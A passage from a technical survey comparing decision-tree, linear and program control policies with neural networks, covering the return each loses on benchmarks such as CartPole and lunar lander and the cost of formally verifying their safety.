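If the true relationship is monotone, a monotonicity constraint excludes only models with the wrong shape. The constraint need not reduce accuracy if the model family can represent every monotone function, and it can improve accuracy when data are scarce because it prevents the model from fitting random dips.

A wrong assumption about the direction of an input's effect can make that input useless. Suppose the correct outputs for five equally common, increasing values of an input are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the designer requires that the output never fall as the input increases. The closest fit by squared error is 3 everywhere, the same as the best prediction without the input, and its root-mean-square error is 1.41. If the correct outputs are instead 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, the closest allowed fit is 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with an error of 1.26, only slightly better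 than the 1.50 from always predicting the average.

Real systems have such peaks. In the airfoil data, Cheon and colleagues found that noise peaks near 1 kHz. They also found that a longer airfoil is noisier at low frequencies and quieter at high ones, so a monotone constraint on length would be wrong in either direction. In their house-price data, by contrast, the predicted price rises with floor area, as a designer would expect.

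Controllers also have some inputs that should have a monotone effect and some that should not. In CartPole, a controller should push right more readily the further the pole leans right. In collision avoidance, the case for climbing is strong when the intruder is slightly below, but weak when it is far below or above. A model that had to be monotone in relative altitude could not represent this.

If a monotonicity constraint has the wrong direction, the two-corner proof still holds for the model, so engineers can't use it to find the mistake. If the safety property rests on the same false assumption, the model will pass verification. Engineers can look for the problem by training the model with and without the constraint and comparing errors on new data. They should also compare errors in rare, dangerous states.

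### From predictions to control

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes TabArena's datasets as independent and identically distributed, meaning each row is a separate draw from the same source. A wrong prediction on one row therefore has no effect on the next, whereas in control one error can affect everything that follows.

Feedback can reduce the effect of a prediction error. On SARCOS, the EBM's error in predicting torque was 21 percent higher than LightGBM's. If an arm received slightly too little torque, its sensors would register the lag and a feedback controller could add more. The two models might then differ in control performance by much less than 21 percent.

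New conditions can have the opposite effect. Billa and colleagues left a quarter of the range of target values out of training, then tested regression models on that quarter. The EBM remained among the best, while decision trees fell in the ranking. This test is closer to control than an ordinary benchmark is, but the researchers chose the shift, whereas a controller's own mistakes can cause one.

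One dataset that Cheon and colleagues used records a robot following a wall. Each of its 5,456 rows contains 24 sensor readings and the correct choice among four movements. The EBM chose correctly 99.85 percent of the time and LightGBM 99.56 percent, or about 8 mistakes versus 24. At ten decisions a second, the EBM would make a mistake about once a minute. The readings come from a robot that was already following the wall correctly. After a wrong turn, the robot could face the wall at an angle absent from the data, and the EBM's accuracy does not show whether the robot would recover.

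## What tree, linear and program policies lose in control tasks

Returns in control benchmarks include the consequences of a policy's own mistakes, so they are a more direct measure than prediction accuracy of the performance lost by restricting controllers to verifiable model families. Most studies that compare returns don't try to prove a safety property, so they measure only the return lost because a family cannot express a better policy or because training misses the best policy in the family.

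### Why trees are hard to train by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning usually improves a neural network by gradient descent. The training program estimates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the return, then shifts all the weights slightly to increase it.

A decision tree does not provide the gradients that gradient descent needs. Suppose a tree brakes when the distance to an obstacle is under 12 m, and the vehicle is 15 m away. Moving the threshold to 12.1 m does not change the action, so the gradient is zero and does not show whether to raise or lower the threshold. The action changes only when the threshold passes 15 m, where it switches abruptly to braking. The choice of which variable to test is also discrete. CART builds trees without gradients, but Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that this procedure does not fit into reinforcement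 learning methods built on gradient descent.

SYMPOL, a method from Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trains an axis-aligned tree directly. To test whether a variable x is at least τ, it computes

test = round(σ(x − τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If x is 12.5 and τ is 12, σ(0.5) is 0.62, which rounds to 1, so the state passes the test. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ, which is 0.24 here. At x = 15 the slope is only 0.05, so training adjusts each threshold mainly in response to states close to it. SYMPOL handles the choice of variable similarly. Each test keeps a weight for every variable and uses only the variable with the largest weight, but training adjusts all the weights, so the test can switch to another variable. The model is an ordinary tree throughout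 training, so it needs no conversion afterwards.

Training is still unstable, because changing a test near the root can send many states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. They also use a neural network to estimate future rewards during training, but the finished policy does not need it. When they replaced this network with a tree of the same design as the policy, the return on CartPole fell from 500 to 136.

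### SYMPOL against a neural network

The table gives average returns over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs. The last two columns are for trees that Marton and colleagues distilled from trained networks. Higher is better, so on acrobot and pendulum, where returns are negative, the best returns are closest to zero.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Neural network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
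|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −80 | −72 | −97 | −75 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | 94 | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −323 | −191 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | 241 | −197 | −150 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after Marton and colleagues removed redundant tests. They lost little or nothing on the first three tasks. On pendulum, the tree meets Kohler and colleagues' threshold of −400 for solving the task, but not Ringer and Tokic's threshold of −200. On lunar lander, where a spacecraft must settle on a landing pad and 200 points count as success, the tree scored 298 points lower than the network.

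The gap between SYMPOL and the network reflects both the limits of trees and the difficulty of training them. The distilled trees help to separate the two. SYMPOL's trees are limited to depth 7, and a method that allows depth 8 could produce any of them, so the best depth-8 tree for pendulum must score at least SYMPOL's −323. The distilled tree of that depth fell 663 points short of the network, and at least 531 of those points were lost because of imperfect training. By the same reasoning, training accounts for at least 93 of the 391 points lost on lunar lander, and the other 298 could come from either cause.

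Marton and colleagues also tried VIPER, but its depth-8 trees did no better than ordinary distillation on lunar lander, scoring −169.

Trees did better in five grid worlds, where an agent sees what occupies the squares around it and must reach a goal. SYMPOL scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on all five. The network did about as well on four of them, but averaged only 0.76 on the larger of two tasks that require finding a gap in a strip of lava, where SYMPOL scored 0.95. A network can represent the same rules as the tree, and this one scored 0.95 on the smaller lava task, so training probably failed on the larger one. Using a tree improved the measured score here because the tree was easier to train, which makes sense when useful tests have the form "is there lava straight ahead?".

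In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal found that policies built from boosted trees were competitive with neural networks on a range of tasks and did best when inputs were structured or categorical. But a boosted policy can contain hundreds of trees, so an engineer who chooses one for its return loses much of the simplicity that makes a single tree easy to check.

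### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of policy families. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 policies from 15 classes: linear policies, five sizes each of axis-aligned and oblique trees, and four sizes of small network. About 35,000 of these were for classic control tasks such as CartPole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games described by lists of objects. They then ran the best policy from each class for another 100 episodes.

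The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but the average policy did not on the robots and the Atari games, even with the best imitation method. No family performed best on every task, though small networks tended to lead on classic control and trees on Atari. Trees gave the best balance of size and return in Pong, and a small network did in lunar lander.

None of the policies, including the compact networks, solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables. The failure therefore comes from keeping the policy small rather than from choosing a tree. It is weak evidence that no compact solution exists, since about 400 attempts covered four games and all of them imitated an existing network. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how large and slow a good policy had to be, which is discouraging for vehicles that must track many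 objects.

Because all these policies were trained by imitation, the study cannot separate the performance lost because a model family can't express the required behavior from the performance lost through imperfect imitation. Keeping the best of many attempts reduces the loss from imitation by an unknown amount.

### Why the lunar lander results disagree

Nearly every study of this kind uses the lunar lander task, and the results seem to conflict. In one version the policy can only switch engines on and off, while in another it can adjust their thrust. Paleja, Niu and colleagues used the adjustable version in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* to evaluate what they call interpretable continuous control trees. Each test in such a tree checks one variable, but a leaf may contain either a constant action or a linear formula.

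| Policy | Engines | Size | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | On/off | 55 nodes | −57 |
| Distilled tree, Marton and colleagues | On/off | 270 nodes | −150 |
| Distilled tree, Ringer and Tokic | On/off | Up to 1,024 leaves | 233 |
| Pruned tree, Ringer and Tokic | Adjustable | 32 leaves | 206 |
| Control tree with constant leaves | Adjustable | 32 leaves | 192 |
| Control tree with linear leaves | Adjustable | 8 leaves | 300.5 |
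| Network, Marton and colleagues | On/off | Not stated | 241 |
| Network, Paleja and colleagues | Adjustable | 68,610 weights | 298.5 |

Axis-aligned trees can evidently land the spacecraft. Ringer and Tokic's large tree scored 233, well above the 149 of the network it imitated, perhaps because that network was overfitted. In the adjustable version, two methods found 32-leaf trees that scored around 200, while SYMPOL allowed its trees up to 128 leaves. If the two versions are about equally hard, most of SYMPOL's shortfall comes from training rather than from the limits of trees.

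The pruned tree's score warrants some caution. Ringer and Tokic repeatedly removed rarely visited branches and measured the return each time. A tree with 126 leaves scored 164, one with 32 scored 206, and one with 31 scored 168. The standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 165 points, so an engineer who picked the highest-scoring tree would probably overestimate its performance.

Paleja and colleagues measured most clearly how constant leaves limit a tree, because they changed the leaves and kept the training method the same. On a lander task, the tree with constant leaves scored 192 points. Replacing the constants with formulas that used two variables per engine raised the score to 258, and formulas that used all the variables raised it to 300.5, slightly more than the large network scored. The tree with all the variables also had only 8 leaves, while the constant-leaf tree had 32. A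 lander needs thrust roughly in proportion to its tilt and speed, and a tree with constant leaves can change thrust only in steps.

This also explains Kohler and colleagues' finding. A small network can combine several variables in one neuron, so it can be smaller than an axis-aligned tree that lands equally well. Their result concerns return for a given size, so a larger tree could still perform well. Linear leaves also keep single-decision properties easy to check, because each leaf still covers a box.

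A tree can also be oblique, meaning that its tests use weighted sums of the inputs. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, encode such trees exactly as ReLU networks. If a tree has one test, whether a weighted sum z is positive, the right leaf can receive the score max(0, z) and the left leaf max(0, −z). The higher score picks the correct leaf, and both scores have ordinary gradients. Panda and colleagues object that methods like SYMPOL compute gradients for a smoother function than the deployed policy, and that the errors can accumulate over many training steps.

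The oblique trees matched neural networks on tasks with up to 32 inputs and 10 possible actions, including lunar lander, and clearly beat oblique trees trained with approximate gradients. Both methods search the same family of trees, so the gap between them came from training, and a better algorithm removed it. The drawback of oblique trees is that their leaves don't correspond to boxes, so checking each leaf requires solving a set of linear inequalities instead of comparing endpoints.

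### Linear policies and simulated robots

In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht showed that simulated robots can walk using policies that only multiply the state by a matrix of weights. Their training method does not need gradients. It runs one episode with a small random change added to the weights and another with the same change subtracted, then moves the weights towards whichever version earned more reward. The resulting policies were competitive with the deep reinforcement learning of the time and took at least 15 times less computation to train. Returns varied greatly with the random seed, so studies that average only a few runs can mislead.

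Networks have improved since then, and a policy that scores high enough to count as solving a task may now be far from the best. Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah, the simulated running robot, as solved at 3,000 points, but the network that Ringer and Tokic used as a teacher scored 8,898.

Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, 44 percent less than its teacher network. VIPER's tree lost only about 4 percent on this robot, but it scored about 1,000 points less than the newer tree, although the versions of the benchmark may differ. The measured loss grew mostly because the newer tree was compared with a stronger network. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the newer tree scored 1,815 against the network's 3,917, and its return varied widely between episodes. On Swimmer, a simpler robot, the tree and the network both scored 355.

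They suspect that the limit on leaves caused the large losses. If so, a bigger tree would recover some of the return, but these experiments don't show how many leaves it would need.

Performance losses were smaller in driving simulations. Paleja and colleagues tested one lane-keeping task and three tasks in which a car must keep traffic flowing on a closed track. The table shows average returns over five training runs. The distilled trees again have constant leaves.

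| Driving task | Control tree, constant leaves | Best control tree with linear leaves | Distilled tree | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 374 | 477 | 395 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.5 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,272 | 1,281 | 1,249 | 1,012 |
| Figure-eight | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,114 | 1,104 |

On every task, the trees with linear leaves either beat the largest network or scored within 2 percent of it. Paleja and colleagues report that the tree did 33 percent better on the multi-lane ring, but this is apparently relative to the average of three networks, one of which scored only 646. The tree beat the best of the three, which scored 1,240, by about 3 percent. On the figure-eight track, a distilled tree with 16 leaves did slightly better than the largest network, so imitation does not always reduce return.

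### Searching for the best small tree

An exhaustive search loses no performance to imperfect training, because it either examines each candidate or proves that the candidate can be skipped. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes a search over all trees up to a chosen size, with thresholds from a fixed grid. The search needs only a deterministic simulator. CartPole has four variables and two actions, so with ten thresholds per variable there are about 42 trillion ways to fill in a complete tree of depth 3.

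The search skips most of the trees because many of them produce identical runs. Suppose a tree tests whether x is at least 1, and the smallest x that passes the test during a run is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so the next threshold worth trying is 3. For CartPole trees of depth 2, this shortcut reduced the number of trees the program had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000.

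The search found depth-3 trees that kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, 20 times the length of a normal episode. Trees can therefore express a perfect CartPole policy, at least from the starting states used in the search, and a depth-5 tree can express any policy that a depth-3 tree can. Marton and colleagues' depth-5 distilled tree therefore almost certainly lost its 54 points because of how it was trained.

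The method works only for deterministic systems in which the policy chooses from a short list of actions, and the number of candidate trees grows exponentially with tree size. Demirović and colleagues also accept that some systems may have no good small tree, though their search can show when that is the case for a given grid and set of starting states.

Engineers can include chance events when they have a complete model with a finite number of states. In each round, *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of every state under the current tree, then uses a solver to find the depth-3 tree whose next actions lead to the best rewards and states according to those values. The paper tests nine models with 256 to 7,958 states and gives each method an hour.

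On a scale where 1 is the best possible return, the trees reached at least 0.94 on three models and between 0.8 and 0.85 on two more. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol, an earlier solver reached 0.05. When SPOT started from that solver's five-minute solution, it reached 0.64 with a tree of the same depth, so at least 0.59 of the earlier loss came from the solver's failure to find a better tree. Even a method designed to find the best tree can miss it if it runs out of time.

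Xiong and colleagues also point out that searching directly for a small tree with high return avoids using its few tests to copy a teacher in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

### Accepting a stated loss

Engineers can also decide in advance how much performance they are willing to lose. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, take a finite model, an objective such as reaching a goal, and an allowed loss ε. Their tool returns a tree whose value from the starting state is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve. It works in four steps:

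1. A model checker computes the best achievable value and a policy that attains it.
2. The tool drops states where the choice of action has little or no effect, as well as states that the policy never reaches.
3. It fits a tree to the remaining decisions and tries to remove branches.
4. The model checker computes the value of the finished tree. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool simplifies less aggressively and tries again.

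In one example, a robot on a hillside has a 10 percent chance of sliding south at each move. An exact tree for the robot had 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduced it to 21, and allowing the probability of success to fall by 0.001 reduced it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down.

With ε set to 0.01, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 benchmarks. For 18 of them, the tree was a single node that selects one action, or a random action when that one is unavailable. In some of these problems, the choice of action mattered little. In a model of processes competing for a shared resource, every scheduling choice was optimal, but a previous version of the tool produced a tree with 171,373 nodes.

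In one model of CSMA, a network protocol, a five-node tree came within a millionth of the best expected time. SPOT's depth-3 trees scored close to zero on two smaller CSMA models. A plausible reason is that SPOT's search did not finish, though the objectives and the permitted tests may also differ.

Most measurements of what a tree policy loses compare it with whatever network was available. Kinská and colleagues instead compare it with the true optimum, and their final check covers the tree that engineers would deploy. If the objective is the safety property itself, ε, the permitted gap from that optimum, therefore limits the entire loss, including any loss from altering the tree until it passes. This limit holds only for the model, which must be finite and small enough to solve. Most of the benchmarks had between 40,000 and 500,000 states.

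The allowed loss must also suit the risk. An allowed loss of 0.01 in the probability of avoiding a collision permits up to one extra collision per 100 runs, which is far too many for an aircraft. The tree's action is also arbitrary in states that the model's policy never reaches, because the tool ignores them. A gust of wind missing from the model could put the real system in such a state.

### Programs as policies

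A program can express rules that would take a tree many leaves, such as "steer in proportion to the distance from the centre of the lane". Like a tree, it is hard to train because small changes to its text do not produce small changes in its behaviour. In an early method, Verma and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, then searched for a program that imitated it. In a car-racing simulator, their programs transferred better than networks to tracks not used in training.

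In a 2025 position paper, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri, Zilles and Lelis challenged the claim, often repeated in earlier studies, that programs generalize better than neural networks. They revisited experiments from four papers and found that networks could generalize as well as the programs after simple changes to training, such as giving the network the same few inputs as the program and using a reward that encouraged more cautious driving. They suggest that programs would show a real advantage on problems that need algorithmic tools, such as a stack for remembering earlier steps. If they are right, the programs that generalize best may be ones with loops and memory, which are much harder to verify than short programs without loops.

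Marton and colleagues' experiments with trees also suggest that the training conditions matter more than the form of the policy. In one grid world, the lava and the goal were always in the same places during training, and SYMPOL's tree learned to follow the wall. The tree's simple form helped the researchers see this fault before the test, but the tree still got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava, as did other kinds of policy. After training with random positions, the tree succeeded.

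Language models may make good programs easier to find. Older search methods could need tens of millions of interactions between programs and the environment. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2025), Liu and colleagues had a language model write the first candidates and then improved them by local search, which made the search more efficient in Karel, a grid world for simple robot programs. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), Hu and colleagues also gave a model images of each program's behaviour so that it could suggest repairs. Their programs performed about as well as networks on two standard control tasks. Gross, as described earlier, used language models to write network weights instead of code.

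These methods could reduce the part of the performance loss that comes from training, because the search starts from a sensible design instead of a random one. They cannot change what a restricted kind of program can express. Results on well-known benchmarks may also overstate how well these methods work. The public source code for lunar lander includes a short, hand-written landing program, which a language model may well have seen. A new industrial plant would be a fairer test because it would have no published solution.

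### Physical robots

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators and mathematical models. The most direct hardware test of these families is in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), where a control tree drove one of 14 small robot cars around a figure-eight track in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory. The researchers presented this as a demonstration of feasibility, so it provides little evidence of how much less return a tree would achieve than a neural network on a real vehicle.

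The performance loss from using these simpler policies could be larger or smaller on hardware than in simulation. A tree with constant leaves changes its action abruptly when a measurement crosses a threshold, so sensor noise near that threshold could cause chattering. In a simulator, chattering lowers the return only if the reward penalizes it. A large network may have gained some of its extra return by exploiting details of the simulator that the real machine does not share. Engineers would have to run both controllers on the same machine to find out which effect is larger.

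## Whether simple policies are cheap to verify in operation

Engineers who accept a lower return from a simple policy expect to be able to check its safety in exchange. They can do this for one decision by one tree, but the work grows quickly when they combine many trees or check a whole run. In one experiment, a solver ran for nearly 17 hours without finishing a proof about a tree with three leaves.

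### From one tree to an ensemble

A program can check whether a decision tree's answer could change when its input moves by up to k. It visits every leaf, computes the smallest move that would take the input there, and looks for a leaf within k with a different answer. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this check whose running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

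When an ensemble decides by vote, the same question is NP-complete, even if each tree contains only one test. In an example from the paper, three trees test the same variable, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The variable is 11 and may move by up to 2. The first tree changes its vote if the value falls to 10 or below, and the second if it rises above 12. Both can't happen at once, so the majority always holds. A program that examined the trees separately would find that two of the three votes can change and wrongly report that the majority could too. To avoid this error, it has to work out which combinations of leaves a single input can reach, and 101 trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^182 combinations.

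Calzavara and colleagues avoid this problem by training "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same variable in different trees are more than 2k apart. A variable that moves by up to k can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so the moves that change different trees' votes involve different variables and never conflict. The program can therefore check robustness in polynomial time. It finds the smallest move that changes each vote, sorts these moves by size and combines the smallest ones until they would change the majority. The ensemble's answer is robust if the combined move is larger than k or if too few votes can change.

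In ordinary random forests trained on the study's datasets, any two trees violated the condition, because trees tend to reuse the same important variables with similar thresholds. The training program therefore selects trees and shifts conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. The table shows results for 101 trees of depth up to 6, with the largest k tested on each task. A case counts as robust if the ensemble classifies it correctly and no permitted move changes the answer.

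| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust cases, ordinary | Robust cases, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Photographs of clothing | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Malware | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Spam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The loss of up to 0.10 is serious, but it occurred in the hardest settings. Across all the comparisons, the loss was usually at most 0.03. The table gives ranges because SILVA, the verifier for ordinary ensembles, could not settle every case. On the digits, with a limit of two minutes per image, SILVA took 22,220 seconds and left 168 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled only two more. The large-spread check settled all of the roughly 4,200 images in 129 seconds.

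*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosted trees, which add up scores instead of voting. If each variable may move by up to k independently, the possible inputs form a box. The program finds the most harmful score each tree can reach in that box and adds these scores. For an ordinary ensemble, the sum is a sound bound but may be too pessimistic, like the interval bound in the lane-keeping example. For a large-spread ensemble, the sum is exact and can be computed in linear time. If k instead limits the total movement across all variables, the problem is still NP-hard.

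With limits on each variable, the large-spread boosted ensembles were as accurate as LightGBM on all three datasets. With the other limits, their accuracy was at most 0.03 lower. For 500 photographs of clothing, the check took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the digits, SILVA was sometimes faster, taking 1 second at the smallest k, compared with 13 seconds for the check.

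Both papers cover small changes around a single input, whereas a safety rule for a controller often covers a wide region. The rule "always brake at 0 to 10 m" corresponds to k = 5 m, so different trees' distance thresholds would have to be more than 10 m apart. An ensemble with such widely spaced thresholds could hardly adjust its braking to the distance. Engineers could instead keep k at 0.1 m and divide the region into 50 slices per variable. This would take 2,500 quick checks for two variables, but about 2 × 10^20 for 12.

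Trees have a theoretical advantage over networks, but even a single tree is hard to analyze for some purposes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about single decisions when every input is yes or no. Finding the fewest inputs that must change to alter the decision takes polynomial time for a tree or a linear model and is NP-complete for a ReLU network. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision by itself also takes polynomial time for a linear model, but is NP-complete for a tree and harder still for a network.

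### One step of a closed-loop proof

To prove a closed-loop property, a verifier follows a whole set of states through time. König and colleagues describe how this works for a tree policy. Each step has four parts:

1. Split the current box along the tree's thresholds, so that every piece lies in one leaf and has one action.
2. Move each piece by applying the model of the environment with that action, and enclose the result in a new box.
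3. Reduce the list by dropping duplicates and boxes that lie inside others. Some verifiers also merge neighbouring boxes into a larger one.
4. Check whether any box overlaps the unsafe states.

One simple policy makes a vehicle brake at 8 m/s² when an obstacle is less than 40 m away and otherwise hold its speed. Each step lasts half a second. The vehicle starts 42 to 50 m from the obstacle, travelling at 16 to 20 m/s.

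In the first step the whole box lies in the leaf that does not brake. The vehicle travels 8 to 10 m, so the new box covers distances of 32 to 42 m. This box straddles the 40 m threshold, so the verifier has to split it there. In the second step, the vehicle brakes only in the nearer part.

| After the second step | Distance | Speed | Stopping distance at the highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece that braked | 23 to 33 m | 12 to 16 m/s | 16 m |
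| Piece that did not brake | 30 to 34 m | 16 to 20 m/s | 25 m |
| One box around both | 23 to 34 m | 12 to 20 m/s | 25 m |

From here on, every vehicle is within 40 m and keeps braking. Both pieces are safe, because even the nearest vehicle in each has enough room to stop. Merging them saves memory but produces a false alarm here, because the merged box includes a vehicle 23 m away at 20 m/s, which is too fast to stop in time. No real run reaches that state, because any vehicle that close has already slowed down.

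König and colleagues never merge boxes, so their lists can become very long. If every box split in two at each step, one box would become more than a million after 20 steps. Even if only one in ten split, there would be about 190 million after 200 steps.

Boxes also become too large when no tree is involved. While vehicles hold their speed, faster ones approach the obstacle sooner than slower ones, so the true set of states becomes slanted. Its area stays the same, but the box around it grows 2 m wider at every step and would cover 3.5 times that area after ten steps. The extra states may cross thresholds that no real run crosses, and the verifier then has to follow additional, spurious pieces.

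Slanted shapes called zonotopes can follow this motion exactly. But a threshold usually cuts a zonotope into pieces that are not zonotopes, so the verifier has to enlarge the pieces. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where their policies switch actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

### CartPole: unsafe trees and long lists of boxes

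All six high-return CartPole policies described earlier passed a ten-step proof, as long as VIPER's, but none passed a 200-step proof. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a tester would need about 5.8 million episodes for an even chance of seeing it fail.

Most of the failed proofs probably reflected real faults in the controllers. König and colleagues also checked 21 trees they had trained with VIPER, with leaf limits from 2 to 128. None passed verification for 200 steps, and for 20 of them the researchers found starting states from which the controller fails.

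König and colleagues' method, VESPA, uses failed proofs to guide further training. When a box leaves the safe set, the program traces it back ten steps to an earlier region. Half of the new training episodes start from such regions and the rest from ordinary starting states. The researchers compared this with the same procedure using only ordinary starts. Both versions kept a retrained tree only if its proof reached at least as far as before. The table gives the average number of steps proved safe over 48 runs of each version. All figures after retraining are lower bounds.

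| | Before retraining | After two rounds | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterexamples | 63.8 | 85.1 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary starts only | 63.8 | 74.5 | 85.2 |

Counterexamples made training more efficient, since the version without them needed ten rounds to reach what VESPA reached in two. But they may also have reduced the return. VESPA's mean return fell to 423, while the return of the version without counterexamples fell only from 496 to 477. Both versions had the same 200-step limit on retraining episodes, so the limit cannot fully explain VESPA's drop, and concentrating on difficult states probably accounts for part of it. VESPA's median return was still 492, so a minority of policies lost much more than the rest.

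Memory was the main obstacle to longer proofs. It ran out in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs, even on an H200, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. The experiment also left out 13 training seeds for which memory ran out before the first verification reached an "unsafe" verdict, so the averages are weak evidence about the trees with the longest lists of boxes.

Over a single step, the boxes were accurate, with a median excess of at most 0.02 percent of a box's width in each variable. These errors mattered over many steps, though. When the researchers cut the part of the starting set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes, the proof got further in 16 of 21 cases. Smaller boxes give tighter results, but the verifier has to process more of them.

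### MountainCar: full proofs in two dimensions

MountainCar has only two state variables, and the car always starts at rest, so the starting states differ only in position. König and colleagues could therefore divide the starting positions into 16,384 narrow intervals and verify each one separately. A typical check of all the intervals took 23 seconds.

None of the 12 original trees was safe. On average, the verifier could prove that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from 55.7 percent of the slices. VESPA produced full proofs in 53 of 60 runs, after at most five rounds of retraining. With ordinary starts only, 46 of 60 runs succeeded, and the mean return rose by the same amount. Much of the improvement therefore came from training longer and keeping only the trees with better proofs.

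False alarms were rare on this task. In a separate test with wider slices, 98.6 percent of the slices without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal. CartPole's starting states vary in four variables, so dividing each variable into 16,384 slices would take 16,384⁴ boxes, or about 7 × 10^16, which is infeasible.

### Continuous time

VESPA checks the state only once per step, but a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m in half a second and could become unsafe between checks. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also covers the time between decisions, by passing sets of states through the tree's tests. According to König and colleagues, the method's proof for MountainCar and a related proof for a neural network covered only 15 to 30 percent of the starting positions that VESPA covers.

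Schilling and colleagues also proved that verifying a tree policy is hard in general. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable even for very simple dynamics, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. With a time limit, it is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Proofs may still be possible for particular systems, but using a tree policy does not guarantee that a closed-loop proof will take little computation.

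### Trees and networks in the same environment

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, provides the best evidence that trees nevertheless help. It verifies both kinds of policy in the same environments. Its method groups states by yes-or-no statements, such as "the distance is under 12 m", and uses a solver to find which groups the policy can move between. If no path through the groups leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for runs of any length. If there is such a path, the method checks whether a real run can follow it. If none can, it adds a statement that rules out the path and tries again.

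Jain and colleagues trained neural policies, or took them from earlier work, and then trained ensembles of 5 to 30 decision trees to imitate them. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, storing aircraft parts for Airbus and steering a robot around obstacles. On the planning tasks, the ensembles were faster to verify than the networks in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. Several took seconds to prove safe, while the proof for the network they imitated had not finished after 12 hours. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks, although a good one was sometimes hard to train on the aircraft-parts task.

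This supports restriction more strongly than a comparison of single decisions does, because the environment and the safety property stayed the same. Part of the advantage depends on Veritas, a solver designed for tree ensembles. When the researchers replaced it with general-purpose solvers, verification took at least ten times as long on all but the smallest problems. Most of the tasks also had whole-number state variables with limited ranges, which makes them simpler than the physics of a vehicle. Jain and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems where a full proof is realistic.

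In the robot task, one neural policy was unsafe because it drove into a wall, but the ensembles that imitated it turned away at the last step. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, since nothing in the training had encouraged the ensembles to behave differently. Engineers who deploy such an ensemble benefit from this luck, but a proof that the ensemble is safe would be wrong for the network.

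In *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani mapped the states from which a controller can safely balance a pendulum beside a springy wall. Their method needs regions in which the controller and the environment together follow a single linear rule. A tree has one region per leaf, whereas a ReLU network with n neurons can have as many as 2^n. The network that the trees were trained to imitate was too large to verify, and the small networks they could verify performed poorly.

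The trees were easier to analyze but not safe everywhere. They controlled the pendulum well when it touched the wall, where a constant action is enough. They did very badly when it leaned the other way and moved slowly, because constant actions could not bring it back. The map for one of the networks had an unclassified region, where inspection showed the pendulum bouncing repeatedly off the wall.

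### Turning a network into an equivalent tree

The comparisons so far involve trees that behave at least slightly differently from the networks. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, removed this difference by converting ReLU networks into trees that choose the same action for every input. The conversion works as follows:

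1. Start with the set of all possible inputs.
2. Look for a neuron that is on for some inputs in the current set and off for others, and split the set there. Skip neurons that cannot change within the set.
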